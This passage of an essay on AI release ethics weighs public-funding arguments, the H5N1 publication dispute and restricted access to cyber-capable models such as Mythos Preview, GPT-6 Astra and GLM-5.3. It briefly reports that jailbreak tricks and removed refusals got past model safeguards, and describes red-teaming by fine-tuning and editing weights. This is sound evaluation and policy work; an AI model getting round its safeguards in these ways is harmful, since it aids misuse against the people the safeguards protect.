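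German taxpayers therefore paid for the method, while a private company paid for the training that produced the weights. The group had published code and some smaller trained models with its paper, and the public could claim those under premise 1. The public had a much weaker claim to Stable Diffusion itself, so public funding is a weaker argument for releasing that model.

### Ommer's reasons for openness

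In five published interviews and profiles from 2022 onward, Ommer explained why his group wanted an open model, and he did not cite public funding as a reason. He gave three reasons in *Our societies needed to be prepared for synthesized images*, an interview with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. A model that ran on ordinary computers would let other people develop new uses for it. By making synthetic images themselves, people would also learn how convincing such images were becoming, which he thought would work better than a warning. And an open model would allow public discussion of the data companies use for training.

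In LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023), he also argued that if only companies with huge data centres could run image generators, a handful of them would decide where research went. In LMU's *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023), he objected that hospitals would have to hand patient data to such companies, and he called for a central German computing facility. He came closest to the public-funding argument when he told ELLIS that a chair at a German university brings valuable freedom and independence. He was explaining why he liked working in Europe, and he wanted academics to use that independence to examine AI critically.

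Ommer also said in re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (2023) that in 2022 the pictures were not yet good enough for most people to take them for real, so it seemed the right time to publish. This reason suggests that he accepted some duty to consider misuse. But the quality of the pictures in 2022 was a poor basis for an irreversible decision. Ommer told ELLIS that image generation was obviously going to improve rapidly, and anyone with the weights could improve them by fine-tuning, as makers of sexual deepfakes soon did.

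Stability AI tried to pass responsibility for the model's use on to users. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes ethical and legal use of the model as "your responsibility". The company also let users switch off the model's image filter.

In September 2022, the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked the government to restrict open-source generative models. Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that sold generative AI, objected in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022). He argued that the law should punish people who misuse a tool and leave its makers alone unless they designed it for harm. This is a version of the objection from free wrongdoers, and it would protect a private company as fully as a university. Public funding adds nothing to the argument if it succeeds and does not obviously repair it if it fails.

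### Publishing a method and distributing a finished model

Building a model like Stable Diffusion from the 2021 paper still took a large collection of images, considerable engineering skill and several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing, so the paper mainly helped laboratories and companies. Anyone whose home computer had a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory could download the finished model and make a picture in seconds.

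A method also has more uses than any one model built with it. Researchers can apply latent diffusion to medical scans or video, and a rule keeping it secret would have delayed all of that work to prevent one kind of abuse. A team publishing a method can reasonably meet its duty by considering misuse, warning of it and leaving out anything of real value only to attackers. It can do much more when it distributes a model, such as filtering the training data or keeping the weights on a server.

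How much publishing a method differs from releasing the thing itself depends on what readers already have. A virologist with a good laboratory may lack only the recipe for a dangerous virus, so publishing it could be as serious as handing over a sample. Similarly, a large AI company has the data and processors and may lack only the idea. Academics who publish such an idea speed up whatever the richest AI laboratories do next, usually without knowing what that will be.

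The claim that researchers bear no responsibility for a company's later product is most plausible when the company only reads their paper. If a firm abroad had trained an image generator from the published method without telling anyone in Munich, the group could not have chosen the generator's filter or release date. But Rombach helped to lead the training and put his name on the licence, so he had some say over the release and some responsibility for it, whether a university or a company paid his salary. Ommer and the other co-authors share that responsibility to the extent that they took part in the decision, though the public record does not show exactly who decided what.

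### The American directive on fundamental research

The best official support for Premise 3 is the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from the United States. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that a good deal of technology was leaking, but that universities and open scientific publication contributed little.

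President Reagan's directive therefore kept the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify the research. Each agency had to decide whether to classify before it awarded a grant, and to review its grants periodically afterwards. Agencies could not restrict the research or reports of it in any other way unless a US statute provided for it.

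Scientists welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a commentary from the American Institute of Physics, called it a milestone and recalled how hard the scientific community had fought for it. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the directive for research it funds, in a memorandum reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claimed that a careful reading of the directive and its covering memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes is large, since Congress can pass new laws and export-control laws already limited what Americans could send abroad.

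An American scientist can fairly cite NSDD-189 against an official who wants to suppress her unclassified paper. The directive is less help in deciding whether she ought to publish it, because it only limits what agencies may do to researchers. Similarly, a law against censorship stops officials from dictating what a newspaper prints, but it doesn't make it right for the editor to publish a frightened witness's address.

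The directive also assumes that an agency can recognise a danger when it awards the grant. The German ministry that helped to pay for latent diffusion was funding work on safer self-driving cars. An official who checked that application for threats to women's privacy would have found none. The researchers themselves described the threat when they wrote up their results. A state that wants to restrict only dangerous findings therefore has to rely on researchers to report them.

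NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. A paper on latent diffusion from an American university would clearly have been fundamental research. Training a commercial image generator on a company's servers looks much more like industrial development.

### Bird flu and the rules that followed

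In 2011 two teams showed how H5N1 bird flu might start to spread between people. The virus seldom infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from one ferret to another until it could travel through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison achieved airborne spread with a hybrid of H5N1 and the pandemic flu virus of 2009. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, and both teams wanted to publish. They argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

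That December an expert board that advises the US government recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Under NSDD-189, the government had no power to order this because the work was unclassified. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The board wanted the missing details to go to scientists and officials with a good reason to have them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified.

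In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the American journal *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The US government responded by attaching conditions to its research funding. In 2012 it told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an agency could not reduce a project's risk enough, it could ask the researchers to leave out details voluntarily, classify the work or stop funding it. In 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and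 introduced a special review for research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, then issued a broader policy in 2024.

The current rules are stricter. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The earlier rules concentrated on listed pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a university that receives federal money for the life sciences must assess all its proposed and current research in the field, appoint a responsible official and train its researchers every year. An independent body examines any project that might fall under the ban. An institution or researcher that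 breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

These rules reverse premise 1 of the public-funding argument by treating taxpayers' money as a reason to restrict researchers rather than to free them from restrictions. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., defended the new policy by saying that the government's duty is to protect Americans and not to pay for research that endangers them, according to VOA. The rules mostly exempt privately funded research, although universities that take federal money have to monitor some of it. An American virologist who switches from public to private funding therefore has fewer duties than before. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the government wants to regulate private research too but needs a new law from Congress.

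Premise 3 also looks weaker, because the state shares the work of judging danger with researchers and universities, who must look for hazards in their own projects and weigh the risks against the benefits before they apply for a grant. An agency can forbid a project, but it relies on applicants to tell it which projects it might need to forbid.

The policy may well be bad. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in a report reprinted by Huxiu that it could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to frighten scientists away from research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*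 (2026) quotes other specialists who fear that the limits will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. But most of these objections concern how the government sets the limits. Lipsitch, for one, agrees that publicly funded scientists should answer for dangerous work.

The comparison with AI has limits because many of the rules exist to prevent viruses from escaping laboratories, and image generators carry no risk of infection. The H5N1 dispute was about publication, and the scientists eventually published everything. It is therefore good evidence that public researchers should submit dangerous results to review, but weaker evidence that they should withhold them. American funders have no equivalent rules for AI models. The new policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences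 policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### Bridgman's exemption and Douglas's reply

Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, argued in "Scientists and Social Responsibility" (1947), two years after the bombing of Hiroshima, that scientists should not have to answer for every use of what they find. He thought that understanding nature demands everything a person has, and that scientists cannot do it well if they also bear this responsibility. If he had to make sure that people used his discoveries only for good, he would spend his life trying to forecast their applications and lobbying in Washington for laws to control them. He had no talent for either, and he would get no physics done. Because society benefits enormously from science, he thought it should let scientists get on with their work and control harmful applications itself.

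Bridgman's argument doesn't depend on who pays, but it fits public research well, since a society that funds scientists for their knowledge might be wasting its money by turning them into amateur regulators. Yet Bridgman sometimes took responsibility for how his own work was shared. In 1939, without any instruction from the government, he announced in *Science* that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them.

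The philosopher Heather Douglas replied to him in "The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists" (2003). She starts from everyone's duty to avoid recklessness, which is knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk on others, and negligence, which is overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Scientists also have the special task of producing reliable knowledge. That task would excuse them from the general duties only if knowledge were worth more than anything it might endanger, or if somebody else took over those duties for them.

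Douglas rejects the first possibility because society already limits research for moral reasons. For example, researchers may not experiment on people without their consent, however much they would learn. The second possibility would defeat Bridgman's purpose, because scientists would need supervisors at every stage who understood the research in detail and had the power to stop it. Even then, the scientists would often be the only people who understood a new result well enough to see where it might lead. Researchers who want to run their own work therefore have to think about its consequences themselves.

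Douglas's standard is fairly forgiving because it covers only what a reasonable scientist could foresee at the time. The physicists who discovered the neutron in 1932 had no reason to expect an atomic bomb, but by 1939 those who measured the neutrons from fission did. Rombach and colleagues clearly foresaw the likely misuse, since they described it in print. Douglas also lets scientists weigh the benefits of publication, so they can admit that a result is dangerous without having to suppress it.

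Bridgman was right that many scientists are bad at forecasting and have little time for it. That is a good reason for universities to provide help, such as a review board with outside members, and for nobody to blame a doctoral student who missed a remote danger. But Douglas has the better argument about a group that has already spotted the danger and is about to distribute a finished model. Such a group doesn't need to be good at forecasting and can still choose what to release, so Bridgman's point is a poor reason to exempt it.

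### How public institutions have released their own models

Two large publicly funded projects have accepted at least some responsibility for misuse. One of them, BigScience, trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. French research bodies granted the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million. The organisers wrote a new licence, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), rather than use a standard open-source one. It forbids uses such as spreading falsehoods to hurt people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion's licence is derived from RAIL.

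Tarkowski, in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, observed that debates about open software had been mainly about sharing, while the people behind these licences treated responsible use as equally important from the start. He also reported that John Weitzmann of Wikimedia objected that restrictions on use are ineffective. Even if Weitzmann is right, the licence shows that a publicly funded project saw no contradiction between sharing its work and setting conditions.

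Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, goes further. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre led the project and published two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the data, code and training methods. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents public, openly built models as an alternative to dependence on a few providers. This reason is close to Ommer's and does not depend on who funded the models.

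Users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading the models from Hugging Face. The team tested whether each candidate model would help with weapons, cyberattacks or child sexual abuse, and one likely and serious risk would have been enough for it to block publication. Because users can remove a model's refusals, the team also made copies without them, tested those copies and gave them to outside evaluators. Although the project is unusually committed to openness, Xu and colleagues keep the exact test criteria private because the criteria could help people with bad intentions.

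| Model | Who supplied the training computers | Where the limits on use are | Do they pass to later holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | French public bodies | In the licence | Yes, on paper |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Stability AI | In the licence | Yes, on paper |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | Swiss public institutions | In a policy that people accept before downloading | Not through the licence |

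The Swiss arrangement is weaker than the French one when people pass on copies of the model. Apertus has a standard licence, Apache 2.0, which allows this and sets no rules about misuse, so someone who gets a copy from a friend has never agreed to the acceptable-use policy. Anyone who passes on BLOOM has to pass on its restrictions too. The difference may be small in practice, because neither team can see what people do with their copies. The download gate also lets the Swiss team send updates to organisations that run the model.

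The Apertus team admits that its safeguards can do little. Testers got harmful answers from the smaller model in 1.3% of cases when they asked directly, but in 31.5% when they used tricks that people had devised to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main protection against deliberate misuse is the models' limited ability. The review before release therefore matters more than the licence or gated access, and will matter even more if later versions are much more capable.

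### Companies, public research and the frontier

The argument does not extend to companies merely because they build on taxpayer-funded research, as every frontier developer does. Drug companies also rely on discoveries from public laboratories, but they are still expected to test a new medicine before selling it. If some early public funding were enough to remove a duty, hardly any maker of advanced technology would have duties.

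Under premise 1, companies would also have to share their models freely. If public funding makes the results public property, OpenAI and Anthropic should be publishing their weights, and Moonshot should not require a separate agreement from large companies that want to host Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies generally treat their models as their own property when they charge for them, so they can hardly avoid responsibility for misuse by saying the models belong to everyone.

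Z.ai is a more complicated case because it grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, a state institution, and several Chinese city governments have invested in it. But city governments buy shares in the hope of jobs and a financial return, not to fund research that scientists will give away. Z.ai decided to sell GLM-5.4 to subscribers first, as one would expect of a business. Its duties before release depend on what GLM-5.4 can do and how much control Z.ai has over the model, as they would if all its shareholders were private.

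For now, the argument matters mostly for methods, because no model that a public institution has trained for open research seems to be near the frontier. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the weights. The larger Apertus 1.5 scores 70.1% on a test of using software tools, slightly less than the 71.6% scored by Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. It scores 42.1% on a set of tasks with very long documents, while an open Alibaba model with less than half as many parameters scores 64.9%. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus.

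Public models lag behind because they lack money and processors, a political choice that governments could change. A national laboratory with enough of both could train a frontier model, and it would then have the same knowledge and control as a company that had done so. The laboratory could not leave restrictions to the state, because the state would be the developer. Government officials would have to decide whether to publish the weights, and they would have the same reason as any company to seek an outside opinion first.

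## Companies deciding who gets access, from GPT-2 to Mythos

A developer can have a duty to keep a dangerous capability from criminals without having the authority to decide who else gets it. Similarly, a caretaker with the only key to a building's medicine cupboard must keep the cupboard locked, but that duty doesn't entitle him to choose which sick tenants get medicine.

Companies can normally choose their customers, and the people they refuse can usually buy elsewhere. But if only one model can find certain flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital has no substitute when it cannot use that model. Its patients may suffer if attackers find the flaws first. Developers have been choosing who gets their best models since 2019, when the stakes were much lower.

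### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could extend a sentence or two into paragraphs of believable text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. The company published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the complete dataset. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

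When it released the full model, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version released in May. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought this was too unreliable for the detector to be used alone. These findings don't show whether the delay did any good. Propagandists may have had no interest in GPT-2, or they may have used it without anyone noticing.

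The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had criticised OpenAI within weeks of the first announcement. It objected to how OpenAI had decided to withhold the model, but took no position on whether withholding it was right. It doubted that any single research organisation could objectively judge the effects of its own work. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model, which led to headlines about a robot apocalypse, but had given academics no access and published only a short list of general risks. The EFF wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such decisions.

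OpenAI had called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for delaying publication of a software flaw. The EFF rejected the comparison because no manufacturer could fix people's susceptibility to fake news, and because OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. OpenAI later partly addressed the criticism by sharing the larger versions with outside researchers, but it still chose the researchers, set the timetable and decided when the evidence was good enough.

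Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about this and later attempts to control how people share models. He found that those who wanted more control had some minor successes but met resistance from researchers and from the institutions they hoped to change. AI researchers advance their careers by publishing at conferences, where they expect one another to share their software. Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, so an author who worries about misuse can't stop others from applying them.

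Staged release also depended on the cooperation of people OpenAI did not control. In mid-2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, said he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his version. He changed his mind after discussions with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, who had no way to stop him except persuasion. Shevlane studied how such controls work rather than who should run them. The resistance he describes shows that many researchers did not accept OpenAI's authority, though OpenAI may still have been right to be cautious.

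### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected less careful developers to have similar models before long. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, so that they could repair their software before then.

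Fortune (2026) reported that the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it was working with organisations responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements. It had consulted its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

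The EFF's objection to the comparison with responsible disclosure is weaker here, because Apple, Google and Microsoft can fix the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos Preview finds flaws. But the complaint about the missing date still applies. In November, seven months after the launch, Ding and Anderson reported that Anthropic had still not made the model generally available. Ordinary customers could use a later model, Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against cyberattacks, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards.

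Outsiders have checked how dangerous the model is more thoroughly than they have checked Anthropic's choice of partners. CAISI's results support Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually capable, but they are no basis for judging whether Anthropic should have given access to a particular bank or hospital.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricts capabilities within a model it sells widely. In August 2026 it delayed GPT-6 Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days later it expanded Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems, and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. The aim was to give trusted defenders advanced AI before attackers could use it at scale, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

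Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Astra to Daybreak customers on 3 September and planned a wider release to paying users afterwards. According to OpenAI's list of safeguards, Astra normally refuses as much for Blue members as for ordinary users, and less for Red members. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. The delay to the general model lasted about a month, but OpenAI has announced no end to the limits on the model's strongest cyber features.

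OpenAI describes Daybreak as open to qualified businesses and security practitioners who do authorised defensive work, and explains how to apply. OpenAI has considerable discretion over who counts as "qualified". The partners named in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* are mostly large companies, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, which will use the models to protect their own customers. A small organisation may benefit by paying one of these companies for protection.

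### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" during training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so it was probably surprised by how well the model could exploit them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

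While the weights were delayed, people could still use GLM-5.3 through subscriptions, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists at $18 to $168 a month. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme and let selected security partners test the model, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Axios reported that Z.ai admitted it would lose this control once the weights were public.

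Z.ai presented the release as an alternative to Anthropic's approach. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools. Hugging Face recorded 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, whereas Anthropic had announced access to Mythos Preview for about 200 organisations. Although one person can download a model many times, Z.ai's approach clearly reached many more people, some of whom will be criminals.

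Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told reporters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai's model card does not include the findings of the safety review, so readers cannot tell whether the partners found a serious problem or, if so, whether Z.ai fixed it. Anthropic later reported that simple techniques often got past the published model's safeguards, which suggests that the review did little to prevent deliberate misuse.

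### The Chinese releases of November 2026

Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November through its own services only. Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had published the weights of earlier flagships in the series. Alibaba promised smaller open versions but gave no date. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, it also filtered the model's training data to remove offensive cyber abilities while keeping defensive ones.

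The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions the company's new security measures but gives no reason for withholding the weights. The reason could be safety, but keeping the weights private also forces customers to buy the model from Alibaba. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card, so outsiders had little they could use to check the filtering.

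Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities before release. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would reach a point where their cyber skills, and soon their biological skills, could do real harm. Ding and Anderson connect the three companies' decisions with a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for serious cyberattacks, so the companies may have been anticipating the law as well as exercising their own judgement.

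| Model | Reason the company gave | Who got what it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Disinformation and other malicious use | A few journalists, then selected researchers | Nine months |
| Mythos Preview | Defenders need time to repair software | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | At least seven months |
| GPT-6 Astra, strongest cyber features | Trusted defenders should have them before attackers | Approved Daybreak members | Since September 2026 |
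| GLM-5.3, weights | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Selected partners tested the model | About two weeks |
| Qwen4-Max, weights | None reported | Nobody announced | Since November 2026 |
| Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, offensive cyber skill | Models may soon be able to do real harm (Tencent) | Nobody announced | Permanent for those versions, unless users retrain them |

Removing an ability from a model treats all users alike, so the developer doesn't have to choose who gets it. However, honest security teams lose the ability too. Tiered access lets them keep it, but then somebody has to decide which teams to trust.

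### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for deciding whether to release the weights of a frontier model. Tse and colleagues wrote it for open models that approach or match the best available in dangerous subjects. They cover misuse and accidents but leave out the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

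Under the framework, the developer should start before training by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and estimating how much more harmful the model would be without its safeguards. Once the model is finished, the developer should attack a copy by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and combining it with other models, to find out the worst a skilled person could do with it. Auditors should have full access to the weights. The developer should also compare the model with existing tools and repeat the relevant tests whenever it significantly changes the training, the model's tools or the form of release.

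The developer sets a limit on acceptable risk by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could get it to do and how well society could cope. Possible misusers range from ordinary people who copy published tricks to groups with resources like the developer's own. The limit is lower for open models than for hosted ones because beginners can use copies that a skilled team has stripped of safeguards.

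The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release, approved users or a hosted service.
- **Red:** The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends release.

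After release, the developer can do much less. It can monitor public copies and share warnings about misuse. Hidden marks in the weights can help it trace altered versions, though people can remove them. Hosting sites can check who their users are. If the developer discovers that a published model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosts, defenders and other developers to limit the damage.

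The framework improves considerably on OpenAI's 2019 list of risks, but it leaves the hardest decisions unresolved. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone alters an open model for harmful purposes. They want developers to set limits by weighing all four considerations together, with no formula or separate test for each. They accept that two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one tolerates more risk. The framework also doesn't establish who should overrule a developer that puts its own model in the wrong zone.

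The release of GLM-5.3 shows how much the framework leaves open. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, use it as an example of careful staged release but do not assign it a zone. Z.ai published the full weights, which the framework allows only for models in the green zone. To justify that, Z.ai would have to show that the risk was acceptable even with the safeguards removed.

It is also unclear how much testing GLM-5.3 needed. Under the framework, an open model needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, if it surpasses the best closed models. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but lost on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). A developer could therefore end up with a stricter or looser standard depending on which test it chose.

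### The objection that companies lack the authority

The EFF's 2019 objection is more serious now that access to a model can protect an organisation from attack. It concerns companies' self-interest, favoured partners, the lack of any way to appeal, and excluded countries.

A developer profits from many of the restrictions it calls necessary. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public advertises how capable it is, and limited access makes the model more valuable to those who have it. Z.ai could sell subscriptions to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before anyone could download a free copy. The public cannot easily tell whether a precaution is sincere when the same company runs the tests, makes the decision and earns the money, though these benefits don't prove that the safety reasons were false.

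Restrictions can also strengthen companies that are already powerful. Cisco and CrowdStrike have access through both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, which helps them compete with security firms that have neither. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's launch partners, are also among its largest investors. Anthropic had a good reason to include them, since an enormous number of people depend on their software. But a small company whose software runs in a few hundred clinics might need the model more, because it cannot afford a large security team.

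An organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down has to ask the same company to reconsider. A wrongly rejected hospital may not learn which requirement it failed or whether a competitor was held to a lower standard. If access later protects a competitor from an attack, nobody will count the rejected hospital's losses as harm caused by the policy.

People outside the developer's country have even less influence. The companies Anthropic named as launch partners were all American. Customers abroad also couldn't vote for the government whose order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The South China Morning Post noted that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards, as Chinese companies courted users who wanted an alternative to Western models. Excluding foreigners can therefore push them towards models with fewer safeguards.

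### Replies to the objection

Developers can reply that nobody else was in a better position to decide. When Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's capabilities, it had the test results and the only copies of the model, while a government agency would have needed time to understand the danger. The EFF's wider group of experts did not exist as an institution. Shevlane warns that, if nothing changes, states will step in only after others have settled the most important questions. Waiting for someone with legitimate authority could mean that nobody decides in time.

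This reply justifies temporary authority. If traffic lights fail after an accident, a passer-by may stop the cars so that an ambulance can get through, although nobody elected her. But she may not charge drivers a toll or wave her friends through first, and she should step aside when the police arrive. Similarly, a developer may withhold a dangerous model in an emergency, but the emergency doesn't entitle it to control access indefinitely or on whatever terms it chooses.

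A second reply is that restrictions are reversible. Anthropic can admit another organisation tomorrow, whereas Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3. The unilateralist's curse also makes caution particularly valuable when several companies have similar models. But lifting a restriction does not undo the harm to those who were waiting for access. A hospital whose patients' records are exposed while it waits for approval cannot restore their privacy, and a security firm may permanently lose customers. Reversibility is an equally good reason to begin with restricted access and to review the restrictions often.

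Developers can also point to outside evaluators. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI have no model to sell, so their results are much better evidence of danger than a company's own. They can still have other interests, since a government may want its own country's companies to lead. The outside opinions on GLM-5.3's delay were not all independent. Wagner praised the delay in August, and in November his employer published the framework with Z.ai. His statement may have been accurate, but an organization that works with a developer should not be the only judge of that developer's decisions.

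Together, the replies support a company's authority to withhold a dangerous capability for a limited time while others check its reasons. They support much less authority to choose among people who would all use the capability safely. To make that choice, the company needs a procedure that a rejected applicant could accept as fair.

### What a defensible procedure would need

Before testing a model, a developer should publish the level of capability that would trigger a restriction. If it sets the level afterwards, it can choose one that produces the decision it already wanted. It should also name the tests it will use, since GLM-5.3 looks stronger than Mythos 5 on one test and much weaker on another. An independent evaluator would then repeat the most important tests and publish the findings, leaving out details that would help attackers.

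A developer that restricts access to a model should choose who gets it according to the reason for the restriction. If the aim is to repair software before criminals attack it, the developer should ask how many people depend on an applicant's software, whether the applicant can fix the flaws it finds, and how well it protects its accounts. How much the applicant spends on the developer's other products should not matter. The developer could reserve some places for hospitals, small companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and help them use the model if they lack the staff.

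A developer can be fair without admitting everyone, because each new user adds some risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having its login details stolen, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A developer might therefore reasonably demand good security and expand access gradually. It can also limit the damage from each theft by monitoring the accounts.

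Rejected applicants should get reasons and a chance to appeal to someone who does not work for the developer. The reviewer would see a list of all accepted and rejected applicants, which would make favouritism towards investors or large customers easier to detect. Ordinary appeals could take weeks, but an organisation under attack needs an emergency route that gives an answer within hours. Hugging Face could have used one in July.

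Each restriction should also have an end date. The developer could renew it with new evidence, for example that many organisations had not yet installed the repairs. If an equally capable open model appeared, most of the reason for the restriction would disappear and the developer would have to justify it again. For Mythos Preview, reviewing the restriction every three months would have meant at least two reviews by November. Z.ai did set a short timetable for GLM-5.3, but a developer of an open model should set a date for deciding whether to publish the weights, and promise publication only if the review goes well.

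No developer in these cases has publicly shown that it followed all of these steps. OpenAI came closer with Daybreak than with GPT-2 because it described who can apply, and Anthropic reported how many flaws its partners had found. A small laboratory could not afford its own appeals panel, but several developers could share one, or a government could fund one.

A company cannot solve the problem of excluded countries alone, because its government may forbid it to give foreign applicants access. It can still reduce the unfairness by having its partners look for flaws in software that people abroad depend on and send fixes to the software's developers. A clinic in Nairobi that cannot use Mythos Preview would then at least get a safer browser.

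## What the law requires of a developer that releases a model

Lawmakers have turned only part of the moral argument into law. As of late 2026, the EU and California require large developers to assess serious risks and disclose how they address them, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. If a release leads to injury, courts decide who pays, often under rules much older than generative AI.

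### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

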